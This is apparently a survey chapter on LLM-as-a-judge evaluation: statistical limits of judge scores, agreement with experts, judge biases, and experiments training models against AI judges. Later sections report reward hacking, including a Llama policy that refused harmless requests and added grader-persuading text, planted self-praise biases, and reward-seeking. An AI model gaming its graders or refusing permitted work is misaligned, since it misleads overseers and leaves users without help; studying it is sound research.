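Many published comparisons have no gold labels, so they can't measure how large a gain is. But a developer may only want to know which model is better. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when judge scores are enough to determine this. They assume an unlimited number of judged outputs, so that the only uncertainty is about the judge.

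For two-level grades, such as accept and reject, a judge's raw scores rank models correctly if the judge satisfies constancy and is better than chance. This follows from the equation p = J·θ + (1 − q0). If J and q0 are the same for every model and J is positive, a higher raw score always means a higher success rate, even when J and q0 are unknown. Vossler and colleagues also consider a weaker condition that lets a judge grade its own outputs differently from other models' outputs. Under that condition, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models.

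With three or more levels these conditions are no longer enough. An invented example shows why. A judge grades answers as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3), and gives two models these grades:

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If the judge is always right, model A has the higher average, 1.9 against 1.8 for model B. Suppose instead that the judge grades poor and good answers correctly but marks half of all fair answers as poor. Then 40 per cent of A's answers are actually poor and 20 per cent are fair, while none of B's are poor and 80 per cent are fair. The true averages are 2.0 for A and 2.2 for B, so B is better. In both cases the judge treats the two models alike and is much better than chance. The judge's grades are also the same in both cases, so no amount of further grading by this judge could show which case is true.

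Adding judges and averaging their grades does not help. Each new judge has its own unknown pattern of errors, so if ten judges all gave the grades in the table, they might all be right or all be harsh on fair answers. Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more levels, there are always some models whose order remains undetermined, no matter how many judges there are.

Rubrics don't avoid this problem, because the total score can take more than two values even though each criterion is yes-or-no. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to clarity and accuracy, and the judge has a J of 0.9 for clarity and 0.4 for accuracy. If training raises the share of clear answers by 10 points and lowers the share of accurate ones by 15, the model has got worse overall. But measured clarity rises by 9 points and measured accuracy falls by only 6, so the total score goes up. This happens even though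 constancy holds, because the judge is better at detecting clarity than accuracy.

In practice, rankings are often better than these results guarantee. Vossler and colleagues tested five benchmarks by recalculating each ranking under increasingly severe violations of constancy. On three, the ranking hardly changed, with correlations above 0.95 between the original and recalculated orders. On the other two, MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH (a set of hard mathematics problems), the correlation fell to 0.77 and 0.86 respectively. Model scores were widely separated in the most stable rankings but close together on Omni-MATH.

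The usual measures of uncertainty barely reflected this. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals based on the judges' average scores contained a model's true rank only 13 per cent of the time on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and 23 per cent of the time on Omni-MATH. Allowing for uncertainty about the judges raised these figures to 89 and 74 per cent, mostly by making the intervals much wider. On GPQA, the estimated ranking was about equally accurate with or without this allowance.

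Even flawed judges can thus rank widely different models with some confidence. Two checkpoints from one training run are more likely to resemble the closely bunched models on Omni-MATH, and two-level grading does not make their comparison reliable if training has changed the judge's error rates. In the example of the false gain, the judge used two-level grades and was better than chance both before and after training, yet it scored the trained model 12 points above an equally good one.

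## Comparisons of AI judges with human graders

The formulas that correct a judge's scores treat human grades as the truth. But people often disagree about hard-to-verify qualities, so a judge that differs from one grader isn't necessarily wrong, and it is hard to know how much agreement to expect. In comparisons of dozens of judges with human graders, the best judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. However, an agreement rate is an average, so it gives little information about which outputs a judge gets wrong, which matters most when a model is trained against that judge.

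### How far experts agree with one another

OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark tests language models on conversations about health. To check the benchmark's AI judge, physicians marked whether replies met given criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually graded each case (one reply and one criterion), and the graders disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. OpenAI reported lower agreement between physicians, at 55 to 75 per cent, presumably because it used a different measure. Agreement between physicians and the AI judge fell in the same range.

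Little of the disagreement came from some physicians grading more strictly than others. The physician's identity explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in grades, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual graders changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly disagreed about particular replies. They split on 38.5 per cent of cases involving the replies with the worst grades, but on 1.9 per cent of those involving replies with almost unanimously good grades. Some of this pattern is automatic, because near-unanimous grades leave little room for disagreement. But a weaker version remained when Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case's own grades from their measure of the reply's quality.

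The odds of disagreement were also about two and a half times as high when a question left out relevant context or had ambiguous wording. They were no higher than usual when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. Clearer, more complete questions could therefore remove some disagreement, but probably not much, because this factor explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

### Correcting for chance

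Raw agreement can look impressive when one grade is much more common than the other. Physicians marked 77 per cent of the HealthBench cases as met. Imagine two graders who never read the replies and answer "met" at random 77 per cent of the time. They would both say "met" in 0.77 × 0.77, or 59 per cent, of cases and both say "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23, or 5 per cent. In total they would agree about 65 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how far two graders improve on this:

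kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The physicians agreed on 77.5 per cent of cases, so their kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician 77 per cent of the time, almost as often as a second physician does, but its kappa and J would both be zero. If a judge and an expert accept the same share of outputs, kappa equals the J calculated with that expert's grades as gold labels.

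Experts agreed more closely on PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their work, with a rubric for each. On a sample of 101 tasks, two experts grading the same replies reached an average kappa of 0.589. The rubrics probably helped, because the professionals had to write criteria that most readers would apply in the same way, such as whether a reply discusses a particular section of the tax code. The HealthBench physicians, by contrast, applied 34 general criteria to a wide range of replies. Akyürek and colleagues also report 93.9 per cent agreement among experts on whether the criteria were valid, which is a separate question from whether the replies met them.

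As judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the PRBench experts very slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (kappas of 0.605 and 0.603). Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse, at 0.535. If these kappas roughly equal the judges' J, all three judges fall short of about 0.71, the point at which the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes more precise than simply counting human labels.

A judge may agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor replacement for them. Suppose two experts each grade 90 per cent of outputs correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82 per cent of outputs, because both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent. A judge that is also right 90 per cent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, agrees with each expert at the same rate, whether its mistakes are scattered at random or all fall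 on answers with a confident tone. Only in the second case would the judge steadily mislead a policy in training.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments, which they call the largest such evaluation to date. They used three sets of paired answers. In MT-Bench, human experts picked the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. JudgeBench labels answers by objective correctness rather than preference. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

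The table shows six of the judges. Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers, where 1 is perfect. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half when every pair appears in both orders. Both measures are for MT-Bench.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability | Position bias |
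|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only part of this gap. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third. Correcting Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 for that would give a kappa of 0.77, well above the reported 0.51.

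Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. Raw agreement excludes every pair that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. Picking a winner in such a pair therefore lowers a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. This matters for claims about training because two checkpoints from the same run often give answers of about equal quality. A judge that consistently picks winners among such pairs is responding to something that people either don't notice or don't care about.

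A judge's performance on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The kappas of all 21 judges fell within 14 points of one another on MT-Bench but were spread over 60 points on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench results are probably close together because people disagree about which chatbot answer they prefer, which limits how well even an excellent judge can match their verdicts. A developer who needs a judge to check medical facts could therefore choose a bad one because it scored well on MT-Bench.

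These results may understate what the newer judges can do, because Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many of these models normally do before answering. Even stronger models have also been released since the tests in spring 2026.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Judges that apply rubrics often have to search a very long output for evidence on a single criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests how well they do this. Of its 2,458 checks, 1,615 concern research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and 843 concern records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens.

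In one example, the criterion was that a coding assistant should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. A user asked the assistant to paste a secret key. It refused, as those instructions required, but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge marked the criterion as met because the assistant had refused to reveal the key, which was good behaviour but irrelevant to whether it had disclosed its instructions.

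Two groups of people labelled every check independently. The groups agreed on 90.4 per cent of the checks, with a kappa of 0.81, and Peng and colleagues settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. Peng and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

| | Research reports | J | Coding records | J |
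|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7% | 0.89 | 89.4% | 0.79 |
| Human labellers, on average | 94.5% | 0.89 | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Median of 18 judges | 90.0% | 0.80 | 79.3% | 0.59 |
| Worst judge | 51.6% | 0.03 | 61.7% | 0.23 |

The best AI judges did about as well as the human graders, even though the comparison favours the humans, whose own labels helped determine the correct answers. This is strong evidence that current models can do such checks. However, Peng and colleagues removed about 6 per cent of the original criteria, including those that called for subjective preference or could not be settled with the available evidence. The remaining criteria are slow to check but have definite answers. RuVerBench therefore offers little evidence about how well judges handle questions of taste or matters that divide experts.

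The judges' errors also depended on the kind of output. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient and often accepted partial reasoning. A judge's strictness can therefore vary, though it may still be constant across two models' outputs on the same task, which are presumably more alike than a report and a coding record.

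Small changes in procedure had large effects. Peng and colleagues tested several on a fifth of the benchmark with six judges. On coding records, telling the judge to require explicit and complete satisfaction of the criterion lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8. Asking about four or five criteria in one request lowered every judge's coding score, often by more than ten points. Developers have a strong incentive to combine criteria during training because they need an enormous number of grades. If they measured the judge's accuracy one criterion at a time, the result may overstate how accurate the training rewards were.

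### Position, length and other patterns of error

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, but it also had the worst position bias. It chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19 per cent of MT-Bench pairs and 37 per cent of JudgeBench pairs. This is reliability without validity, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping changed only 2 to 4 per cent of verdicts.

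Position bias is relatively easy to deal with. A developer can ask for every verdict in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, and the bias doesn't arise when a judge grades one output at a time. Random variation between runs is also manageable. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this variation, and Norman and colleagues summarise that paper and related work as finding that judges repeat their verdicts over 95 per cent of the time at the least random setting, but as little as 70 per cent at a more random one. Taking a majority of several votes by the same judge helps. On RuVerBench, most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, after which only the judge's consistent errors remained.

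Length bias is a greater concern for training, because a policy can easily learn to write longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost none, with a correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Earlier studies found much larger effects. But they used only one set of instructions, and a simple correlation can't show whether a judge prefers answers because they are longer or because they are better. If the longer answers in a collection were better on average, even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation.

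A better test of length bias changes an answer's length and keeps its content fixed. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted flaw, and then padded the flawed answer to about twice its length. A judge passed only if it chose the correct answer both with and without the padding. On the full collection, most of the seven judges scored above 90 per cent on most tests, which fits the finding that length bias has become small. On 245 harder items, though, the best and worst judges were 74 points apart on the padding test. Li and colleagues selected items that at least one judge had got wrong, which exaggerates the problem, but length can evidently still mislead some judges when the difference in quality is hard to see.

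The same study found that judges notice different flaws. On the harder items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.7 per cent, but scored 59.2 per cent when the flaw was a missing qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with lower overall accuracy, scored about 70 per cent on those omissions. On a separate hard set, which Li and colleagues built without reference to the judges' errors, the two judges best at noticing omissions were among the bottom three in overall accuracy. For medical advice, where leaving out a warning can be as harmful as stating something false, the judge with the highest overall accuracy might be the wrong choice.

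The layout of an answer can affect a judge's verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, describes a tool that alters graded outputs and checks whether the judge responds as it should. The researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable throughout. On HarmBench, which concerns harmful content, the judges gave the expected verdict on 68 per cent of exact duplicates on average. When only spacing and indentation were changed, the figure was between 50 and 62 per cent, depending on the change. The judges gave the expected verdict on 77 per cent of longer versions with the same content, so here too length did not appear to be a problem.

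Each test used only about 10 to 16 original items, so one item can move a judge's score by six to ten points. Scores on altered items also have to be compared with scores on exact duplicates. On a benchmark of student essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected mark to only 42.5 per cent of the lengthened essays and to only 37.5 per cent of the exact duplicates. The low score on lengthened essays is therefore not evidence of a length bias, because the judges seldom gave the exact mark at any length.

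### Judges' preference for their own writing

Judges may also favour text that they wrote themselves, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which Norman and colleagues cite. This bias is difficult to measure because a judge's own answers may be better than the other model's. Showing bias requires comparing the judge's verdicts with gold labels. For example, a judge might accept 30 per cent of its own bad answers but only 20 per cent of equally bad answers from another model. If 40 per cent of each model's answers are good and the judge accepts those at the same rate for both, this difference alone gives the judge's own model a six-point lead in measured success rate.

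GPT-4o's rank as a judge in Li and colleagues' study, sixth of seven, doesn't show whether it prefers its own writing. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so such a preference would have given it no reason to pick one over the other. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the ranking that GPT-4o gained no advantage from having written the flawed answers.

A developer comparing models from two different companies can avoid the most obvious form of self-preference by using a judge from a third. Self-preference is harder to avoid with reinforcement learning, because a policy trained on a judge's rewards may come to write more like that judge. An evaluation by the same judge or a close relative would then favour the trained checkpoint over the original. It is unclear how often this happens, but the possibility is a good reason to choose a reference judge from a different model family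 than the training judge.

### Shared errors and the value of a panel

Evaluators usually try to reduce the biases of any one judge by using a panel of judges from several companies, but this depends on the judges making different mistakes. Peng and colleagues examined the errors of three of the strongest judges on RuVerBench: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the judges' sets of errors overlapped by 16.1 per cent for research reports and 20.6 per cent for coding records, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low.

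An overlap of 16 per cent between two judges' errors is high compared with the 4 per cent or so expected if their errors were independent. Overlap here has its usual meaning, the errors that two judges share as a percentage of all the errors that either makes. The three judges were wrong on roughly 7 per cent of checks on research reports, but the observed overlap implies that when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 28 per cent of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote of the three would be wrong on about 1.6 per cent of checks. With the observed overlap, it would be wrong on somewhere between 2 and 6 per cent, depending on how often all three fail together. A panel should therefore be more accurate than its average member, but less accurate than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

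In other tests, panels helped less. Dev and colleagues added and removed violations in the records of agents that had received harmful requests. Their best three-judge panel was right 90.6 per cent of the time, the same as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each achieved alone. The test used only 32 records, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Panels of AI judges are weakest when the judges share a bias. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a study in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged one another's feedback. Most accepted nearly all the correct feedback but also much of the incorrect feedback, so a majority vote would also be too lenient. Correcting the judges' scores with some human labels reduced the largest error more than any way of combining their votes. Models with higher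 ratings in general use were not reliably better at rejecting bad feedback, so choosing more capable judges might not have solved the problem.

Even if a reference panel like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used agrees with the training judge that a policy has improved, all the judges may share a weakness. Human grades on a sample of outputs can reveal a shared weakness, but adding more language models to the panel may not.

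### When more than one grade is reasonable

Kappa, like sensitivity and specificity, assumes that each output has a single right grade. But whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on the reader's culture. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that ignoring this can lead developers to choose the wrong judge.

A grader can be asked to pick one option (forced choice) or to mark every option that seems reasonable (a response set). Suppose ten people must say whether a comment is toxic, and four say yes and six say no. If the six thought "toxic" would be an unreasonable description, then four of the ten consider it reasonable. If the six thought either answer was defensible and picked "no" only because they had to choose, then all ten consider "toxic" reasonable. A website that removes comments when at least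 half of readers could reasonably call them toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, but forced choice gives the same six-to-four result in both.

Evaluations usually reduce such votes to a majority label, here "not toxic". This discards even how close the vote was. Judges also score higher if they resolve doubt in the same direction as the majority. A judge that answers "toxic" in every arguable case would be marked wrong on this comment, even if all ten people considered that answer reasonable and the website wanted the comment removed.

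Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using rating tasks that covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. For each of several measures of agreement with people, they picked the judge that scored best, then examined how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was. In the final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 tasks and nine commercial models, the usual forced-choice methods selected judges that performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using response sets.

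In one case, where AI judges rated the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched human graders best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

The figure of 31 per cent is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled people's response sets by varying the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They could measure that probability only for the judges, and for fluency it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. If it is below about 0.2 for people, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of votes, does almost as well as response sets, though majority labels still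 do worse. The study therefore shows that the usual method can fail badly, but how often it does depends on how people would have answered without a forced choice.

The remedies take fairly little effort. The simplest is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and define clearly when graders should use it. Where that isn't possible, graders can mark every reasonable option. For existing data, asking graders for both kinds of answer on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in these experiments.

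Collecting more forced-choice labels wouldn't help, and neither would prediction-powered inference, because it corrects the judge's scores towards those same labels. This problem particularly affects claims about training when training turns clearly bad answers into arguable ones. A judge that accepts arguable answers would show a large gain, while one that rejects them would show none. Grades from experts who had to choose yes or no would show a gain somewhere in between, depending on how the experts resolved their doubts. The most accurate conclusion would be that many answers had gone from bad to debatable, but forced-choice grades can't record that change.

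### Judges under pressure from training

All of these studies tested judges on outputs that had not been optimised to score well with them. The replies in PRBench and the coding records in RuVerBench came from ordinary released models. Their developers may well have used AI judges in training, but there is no indication that they used the ones tested here. Training a policy with a judge, by contrast, amounts to a search for outputs that the judge rewards.

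A benchmark can easily miss the weaknesses that such a search would find. Suppose a judge misgrades every output that has some unusual feature, and one output in 200 has it. In RuVerBench's coding section, that would affect about four of the 843 checks and lower the judge's score by about half a percentage point. If the judge's mistake is to accept bad work, a policy that learns to produce the feature can include it in every answer.

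Of these comparisons, JudgeBench-Pro comes closest to the pressure that reinforcement learning puts on a judge. It is a version of JudgeBench with features deliberately added to bias judges. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell, most of all on the test that requires a judge to choose the correct answer in both orders. Judges differed in which weakness lowered their accuracy most. But JudgeBench-Pro uses a fixed set of altered answers, whereas a policy adapts to one judge over thousands of steps. In experiments with real training runs, agreement with people on fixed data didn't predict which judges would stay reliable during training.

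## Experiments that train a model against an AI judge

Several research groups have trained policies against AI judges and measured how output quality changed during training. In most of these experiments, the training judge's scores kept rising after quality had stopped improving. In one, the policy also received inflated scores from a judge that was not used in training. A study of short factual questions found no such problem, and comparing it with the other experiments gives some idea of when a judge's scores can be trusted.

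### A strong judge in place of the truth

To find out when a judge's scores stop following quality, researchers need to measure quality at many points during training, which would be too expensive with human graders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller "proxy" models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model's preferences count as the truth by definition, so the proxy's errors can be measured exactly.

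The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling:

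gold score = d × (α − β·d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, β·log d replaces β·d. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a policy could move further before quality fell.

Random errors in the proxy would not normally cause this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score is the gold score plus ordinary independent noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores still improves the gold score, though by less than the proxy suggests. They think the fall occurred mainly because the policy's answers stopped resembling those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but a policy can keep adding length after it stops helping. This is a failure of constancy,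 because the proxy made different errors on the trained policy's answers than on the original model's.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

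In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, real improvement grew with the square root of K or log M, whichever was smaller, where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed and M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. This relationship explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on improvement by only about 41 per cent. The experiments selected or reweighted the original model's answers instead of running reinforcement learning, so the exact relationship may differ in a real training run. But it gives a reason to be more suspicious of a gain when the policy has moved a long way based on little preference data.

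Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their gold model's preferences may differ from what people want, and that their experiment can't detect such differences. They also considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Judges that reason before grading

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges that write out their reasoning before grading are safer to train against than judges that give a grade at once. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights and written reasoning are open to inspection. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned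 to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward the closer their score was to the reference score.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge graded checkpoints on 1,000 new requests. A full run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 processors, half of which only ran the judge. The amount of computation required helps explain why most studies of judges use fixed outputs.

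With non-reasoning judges, the result was like that of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it, and neither did penalising the policy for moving too far from the original model.

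Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their reference scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly to very high levels. But when the researchers read about 100 of the Llama policy's outputs, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests and added text designed to persuade a grader that refusing was correct. The reference judge's instructions already included safeguards against such manipulation, and rewriting the instructions to target this pattern did not help.

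Agreement with the reference judge on fixed data gave almost no warning. The table shows this agreement for 738 answers as Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but penalizes near misses on a numerical scale less than large errors. Here 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement on fixed data | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
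| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking, as without rubrics |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose to very high levels |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose to very high levels |

Training against the judge that agreed most with the reference judge, at 89.7, led to ordinary reward hacking, while training against one at 85.9 led to policies that the reference judge scored very highly. These agreement figures could not have revealed the reference judge's own serious weakness, because a judge that copies the weakness agrees with the reference judge perfectly.

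Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective at producing policies that the reference judge scores highly. When policies exploited weaknesses in training judges that had not imitated this reasoning, the reference judge's scores fell, which exposed the problem. But imitation may also have passed the reference judge's own weaknesses on to the training judge, so that a policy exploiting them would get high scores from both judges. If so, a reference judge becomes less useful as a check the more closely the training judge has learned from it.

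The deception also worked on a judge that had supplied neither labels nor rewards. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent, but only 39.1 per cent on hard prompts. The benchmark's requests were different from those in training, and its judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, also relied on deceptive outputs. It scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

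The two Qwen policies did not reach this level on Arena-Hard-V2, so such a strategy does not always emerge or transfer. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and a judge from another company might have been harder to fool. Still, one success is enough to show that a high score from a judge outside the training loop doesn't establish that a model has improved. The first of the four claims, that the trained model scores higher under this judge, was true for the training judge, the reference judge and GPT-4.1. The second claim, that the outputs are better by experts' standards, was false for the many requests the policy refused to answer, as reading a few of its outputs would have shown.

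### Planting a known bias in the judge

The policies in that study hacked their judges in ways the researchers had to discover afterwards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead built a known bias into the reward, so that they could see when a policy began to exploit it. In their system, called CHERRL, one judge grades each answer against a rubric, and a second checks whether the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature:

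reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and statements praising the answer itself. Wang and colleagues measured quality by the ordinary judge's score, without the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two collections of requests: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

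Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, but at very different times. The table lists these runs by odds ratio, which compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers.

| Planted bias | Training data | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
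| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Policies exploited a feature sooner if it already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, making it more common even before the policy gains much from the bonus. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it held when they changed the size of the bonus.

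In the other two runs, blessings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the policy never began to exploit the bias. The researchers think these features were too rare in its answers. A bonus that none of the policy's answers earns has no effect on training, so the damage a bias does depends on the policy as well as the judge. The policy might still have begun to exploit the bias in a longer run. A developer who knows of a bias can check how often the original model's outputs already have the feature, but a low rate only makes early exploitation less likely.

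Hacking also reduced the policies' actual performance, although not every benchmark showed the drop. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the original model scored 31.7 per cent. Training on VerInstruct without a planted bias raised this to 33.3, whereas training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly better than the original model (10.3) and the one trained without the bias (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gave higher scores for the same features that the planted bias rewarded.

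A model can hack its judge and still score higher than it did before training. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training to use particular words raised it only to 44.4. A developer who compared only the original and final models would see a gain and might miss the hacking.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could tell from training records alone when hacking began. The agent saw the requests, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the ordinary judge's separate scores. Its best version compared answers from early and late in training, and placed the start within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. The test included only runs with hacking, so it can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had one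 planted bias, whereas a real judge may have many that interact. The measure of quality was itself an AI judge, which may have had biases before the researchers added another.

### When the policy follows the grader

All these experiments concern judges that give bad outputs high scores. But a score can mislead even if the judge is always right, because a model may do good work only when it expects a grader to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking and describes a way to measure it.

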